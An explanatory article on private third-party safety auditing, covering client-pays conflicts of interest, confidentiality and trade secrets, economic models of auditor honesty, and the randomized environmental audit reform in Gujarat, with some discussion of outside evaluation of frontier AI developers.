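# Third-party auditing of safety-critical products by private contractors

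## What an outside safety audit is, who pays for it and what a trade secret protects

A third-party safety audit is a check of a product, or of how a company designs and makes it, by an organisation that is neither the company nor its customer. Private organisations do these checks on electrical equipment, toys, medical devices, mobile phones, imported food and, in recent years, AI systems. The manufacturer usually chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement called the client-pays model. People have long disputed how much harm this conflict of interest does. Secrecy is also a difficulty, because an auditor often needs to see designs, code or test records that the manufacturer would never show a rival, and it generally gets to see them only by promising not to publish them.

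*Safety Critical Systems*, Knight's 2002 paper on software engineering, defines safety-critical systems as those whose failure could kill people, cause significant property damage or harm the environment. Its examples include medical devices, aircraft flight control and nuclear systems. Voting machines don't strictly meet the definition, since a miscounted ballot injures nobody, but the people who depend on them also cannot look inside them. Whether an AI system meets the definition depends on what people use it for.

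### Who checks, and what a check consists of

Standards bodies classify checks by who does them. In a first-party check, the manufacturer assesses its own product and may then issue a supplier's declaration of conformity, a written statement that the product meets the requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes such declarations as suited to cases where a faulty product would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it afterwards. In a second-party check, the customer does the assessment, as when an airline sends its own engineers to a supplier's plant. In a third-party check, an organisation with no part in the sale does it. A company's internal audit department does not qualify as a third party, even if it is separate from the product teams. *Frontier AI Auditing*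 (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI developers, places internal audit below its threshold for independence.

People call almost any check by an outsider an audit, but standards distinguish several activities. Take an infusion pump, the bedside device that meters a drug into a patient's vein. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, such as whether the pump delivers five millilitres an hour when set to five, and gives a result without guaranteeing anything. Inspection compares a design or an installed product with requirements, and often rests on professional judgement. An audit in the narrow sense is a systematic examination of records and statements, such as the manufacturer's log of complaints and what it did about them. Certification is a third party's written statement that the pump or the factory meets the standard.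 In accreditation, another body checks whether the laboratory or certifier is competent to do its work. The broad sense of "audit" is the useful one for asking whether outside checks deserve trust.

All of these activities measure a product against an existing standard. An independent technical review is an examination of a design by experts whom the manufacturer does not select or pay and cannot silence. They can ask whether the design is safe at all, including in ways the standard does not cover. Such reviews are much rarer than certificates.

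### One engagement from start to finish

If the maker of the infusion pump wants an outside body to certify it, the company starts by asking several bodies for quotes. Companies generally hire their own auditors in this way even where the law requires the check. *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012), from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, covers US programmes in which regulated firms generally contract with and pay their assessors, while the agency oversees them. Choosing the auditor gives the client its first chance to influence the result, because it can find out which laboratories are quick and which are fussy, and avoid the fussy ones unless a rule prevents it.

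The client and the evaluator then sign a contract, usually with a non-disclosure agreement. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says that a contract with an AI developer should settle what the evaluator may see, how it must handle sensitive information, how it stays independent, and what legal protection it has. A client with more bargaining power can use the contract to shorten the visit, keep control of the evaluator's notes or reserve a veto over publication, and outsiders may never learn that it did. The contract excerpts in OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) include the terms of the agreement itself in the information the evaluator must keep confidential.

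The two sides also agree on the scope of the audit, which is what the auditor will examine and against which standard. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough to give confidence in its electrical safety. Similarly, if the pump's audit covers the motor and the alarm but not the software where a nurse enters the dose, an honest auditor can issue an accurate certificate for a pump that can still deliver ten times that dose. Legislators can make the same mistake. New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring audits of AI hiring tools, but its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much, according to *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a 2026 essay from the Center for Democracy and Technology.

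The auditor then reads design files and test records, interviews engineers and runs tests. Most of the material comes from the client, who can send a hand-picked sample, leave out an unfavorable record, or answer questions slowly until time runs out. An auditor who has done nothing wrong can therefore issue a false pass, a report that a product meets the standard when it does not. Some schemes guard against hand-picked samples. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters for it to re-check products later, using samples from the supplier or the marketplace, and to report to it every year.

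Clients control the evidence in audits of AI systems mostly by controlling access. Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the system's internals, such as the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues reported that most outside evaluators had only black-box access, rarely for more than a few weeks and often for only days. They propose that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as standards for financial auditors already provide.

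The auditor shows the client a draft so that the client's engineers can catch errors, since auditors do misread documents. But the auditor can also soften findings at this stage, for example by changing "failed" to "needs improvement". Brundage and colleagues propose that the company comment only at fixed points, and that its comments be documented and, where appropriate, included in the final record, so that readers can see what the company objected to and how the auditor responded. Any remaining disputes would go to arbitration or a similar procedure.

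A full final report gives the audit's scope, findings and reasoning, any reservations, and how confident the auditor is in the findings. Usually only the company's board and executives read it, and sometimes a regulator. The public may get a summary or a redacted version, with some passages removed. Often less is published. Certifiers of management systems, for example, publish lists of the organisations they have certified and what each certificate covers. If a product fails its audit, the company may be able to fix it and try again, or go to another auditor, without any public record of the failure.

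Whether anything more is published depends on the contract. OpenAI requires its outside testers to submit publications for its approval, which it describes as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. In questionnaire answers printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), the company also said that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards, the documents it publishes about new models, although it shows evaluators any summary of their work before release. Several testers, including the non-profit evaluators METR and Apollo Research, have published substantial reports under these terms, but outsiders cannot tell what those reports contained before the company read them.

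### Who the checkers are

The pump maker's arrangement is one of several, which differ mainly in who chooses the auditor and who can grant approval.

Voluntary testing laboratories work for manufacturers that want a safety mark on their products. Underwriters Laboratories in the United States is the classic example. Brundage and colleagues observe that companies will pay for such a mark if buyers avoid products without one. A manufacturer selling to factories may have little choice, however, because the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration requires products used in workplaces to meet safety requirements and recognises private laboratories to assess them.

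In the European Union, the pump would have to go to a notified body, a private organisation that a member state has designated to assess products before they go on sale. TÜV SÜD in Germany is one. The manufacturer chooses which notified body to use and pays its fee.

Delegated authority goes further, because a private party exercises the regulator's own power to approve a design. Sometimes that party is the manufacturer's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has long let Boeing employees approve parts of Boeing's aircraft designs on its behalf. Most American third-party programmes do not delegate this power. ACUS says that in these programmes the assessor performs technical tasks and the agency relies on the results but keeps its legal authority and remains responsible for the outcome.

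Government inspectors are the older alternative to private auditors. The US Department of Agriculture inspects meat and poultry products, and the packing company cannot choose a different agency.

A US federal judge can also appoint an expert and set the fee. This comes close to independent technical review, except that in civil cases the parties usually pay the expert. In 1996, Judge Sam Pointer appointed four scientists to assess the evidence on whether silicone breast implants caused disease. Manufacturers and plaintiffs had each hired their own experts on the question. More often, a judge orders a manufacturer to open its records or source code to experts working for the other side.

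### Where an auditor's loyalties can divide

The plainest conflict of interest is that the client pays the auditor. A fee that depended on a favourable finding would be indefensible, and OpenAI states that it never makes payment contingent on results. But an auditor on a flat fee may still want next year's contract, especially if the client provides much of its income. Financial auditing has rules of thumb for this, which typically treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that auditors of frontier AI could stay under such a limit, because there are so few companies to audit.

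Non-audit services are consulting, engineering or other work that an auditor sells to the firm it audits. They add to the money the auditor has at stake and can leave it checking something it helped design. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting.

An individual auditor may also hold shares in the audited firm, have worked there recently, or hope to work there soon. Shareholding is a particular problem in AI because many of the people who understand the most advanced systems own equity in the companies that build them, and excluding them all could leave too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company under audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. Long acquaintance can weaken an auditor's judgement even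 when no money is involved, which is the argument for rotating auditors.

Dependence on future access is the least familiar conflict and, for AI, perhaps the hardest to remove. Some of OpenAI's assessors decline payment, but they still need the company to let them test the next model. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out in its review of earlier work that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Even an evaluator with no financial ties can therefore have a reason to soften a finding. A crash laboratory can avoid this conflict by buying its cars from a dealer.

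### Why a reviewer may see something and not publish it

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Source code and manufacturing methods can qualify, and the protection lasts only while the information stays secret.

This is why a manufacturer can let an auditor see a great deal while strictly limiting what the auditor may disclose. When the pump maker shows its source code to an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement, the code stays secret, and the agreement is itself one of the reasonable steps. If the auditor printed the code in a public report, it would no longer be secret, and competitors could study it. Similarly, in one of OpenAI's contract excerpts, the duty of confidentiality generally ends two years after disclosure, but for a trade secret it continues for as long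 as the information remains one.

Contracts can cover much more than trade secrets. Another OpenAI excerpt defines the evaluator's own work product as the company's confidential information, including anything the evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model. Under that clause, a tester who found a dangerous flaw before release would need written approval to describe it in public, even if the flaw had no commercial value to a rival.

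Other grounds for redaction include privacy law, export controls and the risk that a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard could help someone do so. Outside readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph hides a valuable method, a security weakness or an embarrassment. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company publishes only a summary, the auditor, who has read the full report, should attest that the summary is fair.

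## The case for and against private auditors, and the economics of client payment

Government inspectors could in principle do all of this checking, but legislatures leave much of it to private auditors for good practical reasons. The main objections are to the client-pays model, in which auditors depend on fees from the clients they audit. Since around 1980, economists have tried to work out when such auditors will report honestly.

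### The case for private auditors

The main argument for private auditors is that they can more easily hire experts. A person who checks flight-control software has to understand it nearly as well as the people who wrote it. Few people do, and manufacturers bid up their pay. Civil service pay scales often can't keep up, whereas a private auditor can raise its fees to pay higher salaries. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments also find it hard to keep such specialists and to adapt quickly as AI systems change. They propose that private organisations audit the leading AI developers while governments set minimum standards, supervise the auditors and punish negligent ones.

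The staff numbers they report don't fit this argument very well. They estimate that METR had 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding. A government willing to spend can evidently hire such people, but the institute's American counterpart had substantially fewer resources, so a country can't count on having a strong public team.

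When thousands of products need similar tests, private laboratories can also expand quickly to meet demand, while a public agency has to wait for its budget. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine auditing regimes, mostly American. Public bodies did much of the auditing in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation, where failures can be severe. Private parties did most of it for radio-frequency devices, which are numerous, varied and relatively harmless. The study didn't measure whether the audits work, so it can't show which arrangement is safer. But it suggests that speed is a good argument for private laboratories that test phones and a weaker one for private auditors of advanced AI, which has so few developers that a public body could plausibly keep up. As a rough first estimate, Stein and colleagues think that body would need hundreds of staff.

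An auditor that works for several manufacturers can compare them. If it has examined six infusion pumps, it may know which alarm designs nurses tend to ignore, and can look for the same fault in the seventh. This is an advantage over self-assessment, but not over government inspectors, who also see many firms. However, Buck, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood, points out on the forum LessWrong that companies become less willing to share private information with an assessor that will use it to rank them against their rivals.

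The political argument for private auditing is that a government that writes the rules, inspects the products and punishes the makers has a lot of power over an industry, and could use it to favour its friends. Brundage and colleagues see private auditing as a way to spread oversight across institutions that fail in different ways. But private checkers can become powerful too, as Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) show for bond-rating agencies in a draft of *The Credit Ratings Game*. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category for agencies whose ratings it recognised. Seven firms initially qualified, mergers reduced them to three, and for years the SEC refused to admit new ones. Moody's, one of the three, had operating margins above 50% for six years running.

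### The case against

The obvious objection to private auditors is that they depend on their clients, a problem that MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* also describes in financial auditing. Defenders reply that every payer has its own interests. A ministry may want the national manufacturer to succeed, and an insurer may care only about the harms it has to cover. Stahl and Strausz (2017), in *Certification and Market Transparency*, add that the seller of a shoddy product would like to bribe the certifier no matter who pays the fee. That is true, but a client that pays the fee can influence the auditor without a bribe, because it can hire a different one next year.

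Auditors can also keep clients happy, and protect themselves from lawsuits, by working through a checklist without asking whether the product is safe. Checklists do make results comparable and give lenient auditors less discretion. But client payment does not always lead to box-ticking. Companies pay penetration testers to try to break into their computer systems, and good testers look for holes that no checklist mentions. The difference is probably that these companies want to find the holes because a real break-in would hurt them, whereas a manufacturer often buys a safety certificate mainly to show it to other people.

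Even an accurate certificate can create a false sense of safety. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing: the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, while auditors promise much less. A hospital that sees a certificate on a pump may likewise stop doing its own tests. A report that states its limits clearly helps the hospital's engineers but does little for a nurse who never sees it.

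Private auditing also makes responsibility harder to assign. After an accident, the manufacturer can point to the certificate, the auditor to its narrow contract, and the regulator to the auditor. One benefit of audits, according to Brundage and colleagues, is that they help companies show they took reasonable care when deploying AI. That benefit also gives a company a reason to want an easy audit. Legislators could make manufacturers fully liable whatever the certificate says, but then the certificate would be worth less to manufacturers and fewer would volunteer to buy one.

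Relying on private auditors may slowly weaken the regulator. Engineers learn by examining products, and an agency that only reads auditors' summaries may lose the people who can tell a good summary from a bad one. Stein and colleagues warn that private auditors don't always have a reason to share what they learn, and recommend that public bodies have access to the auditors' information as well as the manufacturers'. They report that in several industries, including aviation and the life sciences, public bodies learned through continued access, wrote more standardised guidelines and over time let private auditors take on more of the work. This suggests that a regulator should build up its own skill before it delegates, so that it can judge its contractors.

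### What a client is worth to its auditor

The classic analysis of how much dependence on a client distorts an audit comes from two papers that Linda DeAngelo, an accounting researcher, published in 1981. An auditor's first year with a client costs more than later years because the auditor has to learn how the company works. Auditors competing for a new client can therefore bid below their first-year cost, a practice called low-balling, and the winner earns the money back in later years through fees above cost. The auditor gets these later profits, which economists call client-specific quasi-rents, only if the client stays.

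A client that threatens to leave is therefore threatening the auditor's future profits. Those profits are why the auditor is tempted to be lenient, since by then it can't recover its first-year loss by being either strict or lenient. The client probably won't leave over every quibble, because a new auditor would have to learn its systems from the beginning.

In *Auditor size and audit quality*, DeAngelo (1981) defined audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Dependence on a client's fees most directly affects whether the auditor reports a breach. She argued that having other clients discourages an auditor from covering up for one of them, because some of the others would leave if they found out. A large auditor has more profit to lose in this way and depends less on any single client,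 so it should be more independent than a small one.

Simunic and Stein (1986), in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*, doubted this reasoning. The low-balling argument depends on auditors becoming significantly more efficient as they get to know a client, which nobody had shown empirically. They also found the link between the size of the deposit and the chance of discovering a problem very vague. An auditor with a lot to lose has good reason to report the problems it finds, but it may not know where to look for them.

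A large auditing firm's total size can also hide how much its local offices, which sign their own clients and write their own reports, depend on individual clients. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, found that the largest client of each of the five biggest accounting firms made up less than 0.2% of the client sales that the whole firm audited, while the average client made up about 8% of the sales audited by its local office. They then checked whether auditors of 2,439 American companies with losses or negative cash flow in 1996 warned that the company might not survive the next year. Offices were more likely to issue this warning about clients that mattered more to them, which is the opposite of what we would expect if dependence on fees made auditors lenient. The likely explanation is that a botched audit of an important client brings worse publicity and bigger lawsuits.

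This is a serious reply to the argument from dependence. Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent it to the SEC when the agency was proposing to stop auditors from selling consulting to audit clients. But the study didn't examine consulting fees, and it used clients' sales as a stand-in for audit fees. It also concerns an unusually visible kind of mistake, since everyone can see when a company goes bankrupt soon after a clean audit, whereas a pump that occasionally gives the wrong dose may go unnoticed for years.

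### When a false pass pays

A small calculation shows how these incentives trade off. Suppose that an auditor has found that the infusion pump fails the standard, and must decide whether to say so. Let q be the chance that an honest failing report loses the client, and V the present value of the client's future profits to the auditor. Let p be the chance that a false pass comes to light, and L what the auditor would then lose in damages, penalties and other business. Honesty costs the auditor qV on average and a false pass costs it pL, so if only money matters, a false pass pays when

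qV > pL.

Suppose the auditor earns $0.3 million a year in profit from the audit and has a discount factor of 0.9, meaning it values a dollar next year at 90 cents today. Its future profits are worth 0.3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …), which is 0.3 × 9, or $2.7 million. If q is 0.5, an honest report costs the auditor $1.35 million on average. If L is $20 million, honesty is more profitable only if p is above 1.35/20, or 6.75%.

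Now suppose the auditor also earns $1 million a year in profit from consulting for the same client, and would lose that too. V rises to 1.3 × 9, or $11.7 million, and honesty is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is above about 29%. The threshold rises because the client is worth more to the auditor, even if the consulting is excellent and has nothing to do with the pump.

The table shows variations on the example. In the third row, any exposure comes ten years later, which reduces the present value of the $20 million loss to about $7 million. In the fourth, the auditor is small and would go bankrupt after losing $5 million.

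| Situation | q | V ($ million) | L ($ million) | Honesty pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | 0.5 | 2.7 | 20 | 6.75% |
| Audit and consulting | 0.5 | 11.7 | 20 | 29% |
| Audit only, exposure after ten years | 0.5 | 2.7 | 7 | 19% |
| Audit only, small auditor | 0.5 | 2.7 | 5 | 27% |
| Audit only, random assignment | near 0 | 2.7 | 20 | near 0 |

In the last row, someone other than the client assigns auditors at random, as researchers did with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. A failing report then doesn't affect whether the auditor gets the next job, so q is close to zero and even a small risk of exposure makes honest reporting more profitable. But this works only if the client has no other way to reward the auditor. If the auditor also sold the client $1 million of consulting a year, and had a 50% chance of losing that work after an honest report,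 the threshold would be 22.5%.

Nobody knows p for safety audits, but there is an estimate for a related problem in finance. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, its former clients came under intense scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and investors. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) compared the frauds exposed at these companies with those exposed at other companies, and estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are exposed in normal times, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. If p were about a third, the auditor who sells only audits would do much better by being honest. The one who also sells consulting would do only slightly better, and the estimate is too imprecise to be sure of that, because that auditor's threshold of 29% is inside the interval.

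The comparison with financial auditing probably makes safety auditing look better than it is. Large listed companies have investors and lawyers who profit from finding fraud, while a dangerous pump may come to light only if someone notices a pattern in scattered injuries. Even when people learn that a product was dangerous, they may not blame the auditor, who can say that the manufacturer hid the evidence.

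The model leaves out several other things. It assumes that the auditor has already found the fault, so it can't describe an auditor who deliberately avoids looking for faults. It includes reputation only as part of L, but a reputation for strictness can also attract manufacturers whose customers insist on a respected mark. It can also deter other manufacturers, in which case honesty loses the firm more than one client. The model omits professional norms, although many engineers would refuse to sign a false report at any price. It also treats the firm as a single person, when the partner who would lose the client this year may have retired by the time the false pass harms the firm.

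### Shopping for a pass, and certificates that reveal little

The value of q depends partly on how easily the client can find a softer auditor. But a client may also be able to get a faulty product passed by hiring several honest auditors and showing buyers only the best report. Suppose that every auditor is honest but mistakenly passes one faulty pump in five, and that their mistakes are independent. A manufacturer that can use only one auditor will get a faulty pump passed 20% of the time. If it can choose between two auditors' reports, the chance rises to 36%, and with five it is 67%.

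Bolton and colleagues (2012) modelled this problem for credit ratings. A company wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad, and a rating agency examines it with a test that is right more often than not. The company sees the rating before deciding whether to buy it. Some investors understand everyone's incentives, and others take ratings at face value. In the model, agencies inflate ratings when more investors are trusting or when being caught would hurt the agency less. Bolton and colleagues expect both conditions to hold in a boom.

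They also found that two agencies can be worse for investors than one, even if both rate in the same way, because the company gets a second chance at a good rating and can hide the bad one. In support, they cite 2008 work by Becker and Milbourn, who found that corporate bond ratings became friendlier to the companies and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share. Safety certificates have a similar mix of readers, since a hospital's engineers may know which laboratories are lenient but its patients don't. In this model, making companies pay before they see the rating and publishing every rating would stop them from shopping for good ratings, but an agency that gets paid regardless has less reason to do careful work.

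*Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in some markets a monopoly certifier earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard. Suppose pumps are worth anywhere from $0 to $100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and buyers can't tell them apart. The certifier gives the same certificate to every maker who pays. Buyers assume that a pump without a certificate is worthless, and they will pay $50, the average value, for a pump with one. Every maker, even the maker of the best pump, will then pay almost $50 for the certificate, because an uncertified pump would sell for nothing. The certifier therefore collects nearly all the money buyers spend, even though its certificate gives them no information about quality.

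Lizzeri also showed that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. Bolton and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result, but under different assumptions. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers commit in advance to what they will disclose, and buyers correctly interpret a vague or missing certificate. When many buyers are trusting and clients can hide a bad result, as is common with safety certificates, the pessimistic result seems the better guide.

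The certificate in this example is also less useful for safety than it looks, because the example holds the makers' quality fixed. In reality, manufacturers decide how safe to make a product. *Opacity and Honest Certification* (2013) argues that a certifier has to reveal something about quality to give producers a reason to invest in it. If an excellent pump and a barely adequate one get the same certificate, the maker of the barely adequate one has little reason to improve it.

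Many certificates reveal only that a product passed. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what to disclose, and that a planner acting for society could do better by raising the standard. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on product labels, cites Underwriters Laboratories as a certifier that typically keeps exact test results confidential. It also contrasts two American energy labels, the voluntary Energy Star, which shows only that an appliance has met a standard, and the compulsory EnergyGuide, which gives the appliance's energy use and expected running cost. A regulator that wanted manufacturers to compete on safety could require detailed labels like EnergyGuide.

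Stahl and Strausz give the best economic defence of client payment. If sellers pay for certification, buyers learn something even when a seller doesn't get certified, because the maker of a good product would have paid to prove it. If buyers pay, they can't infer anything from a missing certificate, since perhaps nobody checked the product. A certifier that sells to buyers also profits from their uncertainty, and in the model it sets its price to keep them uncertain. Seller payment therefore makes the market more transparent and earns the certifier more.

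The argument has limits as a defence of safety audits. Stahl and Strausz assume the certifier is honest, although they call capture a primary concern. Where the law requires every product to have a certificate, a manufacturer reveals nothing by choosing to get one, so the main advantage of seller payment disappears. Stahl and Strausz also found that buyer payment can be better for society if someone subsidises certification to below its cost. Stiftung Warentest, a subsidised German tester of consumer goods, used to order its samples from manufacturers, but switched to buying products off the shelf after it found that manufacturers were manipulating the samples.

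### Bias without corruption

The calculation with q and p describes an auditor who knows the pump failed and considers lying about it. In *Why good accountants do bad audits*, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) argued that most bad audits are unintentional. An auditor who would like the client to pass will, without noticing, accept favourable evidence too easily and find reasons to discount the rest, then sign a report they sincerely believe.

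Several features of auditing encourage leniency towards the client. Standards leave room for judgement. The auditor usually starts from the client's own figures or explanation, and people are more willing to endorse someone else's proposal than to make the same one themselves. A strict report immediately hurts people the auditor knows, while a lenient one may hurt strangers later. Once an auditor has let a small problem pass, being strict the next year means admitting the earlier mistake.

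Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, propose that self-interest affects people quickly, without effort and often without their knowledge, whereas applying a professional duty usually takes deliberate thought. When the two conflict, self-interest therefore tends to influence people first. They also cite the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who wrote that people ask whether they can believe something when they want to believe it, and whether they must when they don't.

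Deliberate thought is also the first thing to suffer when people are busy. In an experiment that Moore and Loewenstein describe, people memorised a number and then chose between cake and fruit salad. Those who had to remember two digits were much more likely to choose the fruit salad than those who had to remember seven. Choosing a dessert is very different from auditing a pump, and Moore and Loewenstein present their account of conflicts of interest as an argument, not a proven result. But auditors with a deadline and a thousand pages of test records are probably affected too.

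*Harvard Professor: Audit Fraud Not the Real Problem* (2002), a news report, describes an experiment that Bazerman and colleagues ran on full-time auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors were much more likely to approve a company's questionable accounting if the researchers had told them the company was their client. The company was hypothetical, so the auditors had no real fee to protect.

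If this is right, heavier penalties will do less than the formula implies. Raising L deters an auditor who is tempted to lie, but one who sincerely believes that the pump passed sees no risk in saying so. Heavy penalties might still make auditors keep better records or ask a colleague to check their work. Taking away the client's power to choose the auditor should help in both cases, because it removes much of the auditor's reason to want a pass.

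The remaining risk of bias depends on how much judgement the audit requires. An auditor who decides whether a manufacturer has considered enough ways its software could fail has far more room for bias than a laboratory that only measures whether a pump delivers five millilitres an hour.

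## Experiments on auditors paid by the firm they audit

Researchers can't easily tell from ordinary audits how often auditors issue false passes, because usually nobody knows what an honest audit would have found. One way around this is to repeat the auditor's measurements, as economists did with factories in Gujarat, India. Another is to give many experts the same file and vary only who appears to have hired them, as psychologists have done in the laboratory.

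### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections had failed to enforce the pollution limits. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

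The court had considered conflicts of interest. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and could lose its certification for filing false reports. But *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audits were unreliable. The industry went to court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator never followed up on the reports.

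Low prices may explain the inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. An auditor paid 24,000 rupees could hardly make a profit without skipping measurements. Duflo and colleagues add in a longer report on the experiment, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their auditing businesses to concentrate on consulting, because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

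### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them by lottery for a four-part reform, and the other 240 kept the old system.

The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant could not swap a strict auditor for a lenient one.

Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool that the researchers had raised for the study. The fee was enough to pay for the measurements and leave a modest profit.

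Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, at the same points in the plant and with the same methods, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that 20% of readings would be checked but not which ones. The colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class, so they could not win business from them.

In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

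error = (auditor's reading − college's reading) ÷ standard deviation of the colleges' readings.

Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how much readings vary between plants, puts different pollutants on the same scale. The researchers averaged the water errors and the air errors separately, then averaged the two results. A score of zero meant the auditor agreed with the college on average, and a negative score meant the auditor had reported too little pollution. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

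Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took unannounced measurements at some of the plants under the old system. The researchers used these results only to check how honestly the ordinary auditors reported, and didn't pass them to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay.

### What the auditors reported

The clearest results are for particulates, the small particles and droplets in boiler smoke, which have a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors reported nearly three-quarters of the plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit.

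| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that auditors placed just below the particulate limit | 73% | 39% |
| Plants that the colleges placed there | 19% | 14% |
| Extra passes in auditors' readings compared with the colleges', all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The auditors' readings bunched below the limit, but the colleges' readings did not. If the bunching had an innocent cause, such as factories cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, it would have appeared in both sets. The colleges also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor has no obvious reason to hide a good result, so it seems that many auditors wrote in a safe number without measuring anything, rather than lowering bad readings. The earlier calculation with q and p doesn't cover this kind of failure.

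A single mismatch proves little, because a plant's pollution changes from day to day, but these changes should raise readings about as often as they lower them. Across all pollutants, the colleges found 56% of readings at plants under the old system to be within the limits, while the auditors reported a share 29 percentage points higher. The reform reduced these false passes by about 80%. The 29-point figure may not be exact for the whole market, because the researchers were more likely to send the colleges to plants whose auditors also worked under the reformed system.

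In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, which made it possible to compare the same firm's reports under each. Over the whole experiment, a firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading was within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant than when the plant had hired it. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better firms joining the reform. A stricter comparison, which subtracts the colleges' reading from the auditor's, found a difference in the same direction, but it used far fewer readings and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

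### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants in both groups. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations. They argue against the cap because those plants also had records of violations and high readings for other pollutants. Their argument is reasonable, but the size of the fall is less certain than the improvement in the audits.

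The share of readings within the legal limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, because the worst polluters made most of the reductions. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than 50% over. Only the dirtiest plants therefore faced a serious threat from an honest audit, which is why they did most of the cutting. If the regulator had ignored the reports, better audits would probably have produced more accurate reports without reducing pollution. About 30% of the plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, often without being punished.

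The researchers also tested extra government inspections, on a larger sample of plants. Inspections rose from about 1.4 to 3.1 a year, and the regulator issued more citations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The estimated fall was 0.10 standard deviations, with a margin of error wide enough to include the 0.21 from the audit reform, so the results don't show that private auditors work better than government inspectors.

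Duflo and colleagues estimate that the audit reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits from lower pollution. They call these figures far from definitive because they had no good local estimates of the harm each pollutant does. The study convinced the regulator to adopt random assignment and double-checking in January 2015, according to 3ie, a non-profit organisation that helped fund it.

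### Which part of the reform mattered

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four elements, because every plant in the reformed group got the same package. Testing every combination would have required splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, which would have been too small to give clear answers.

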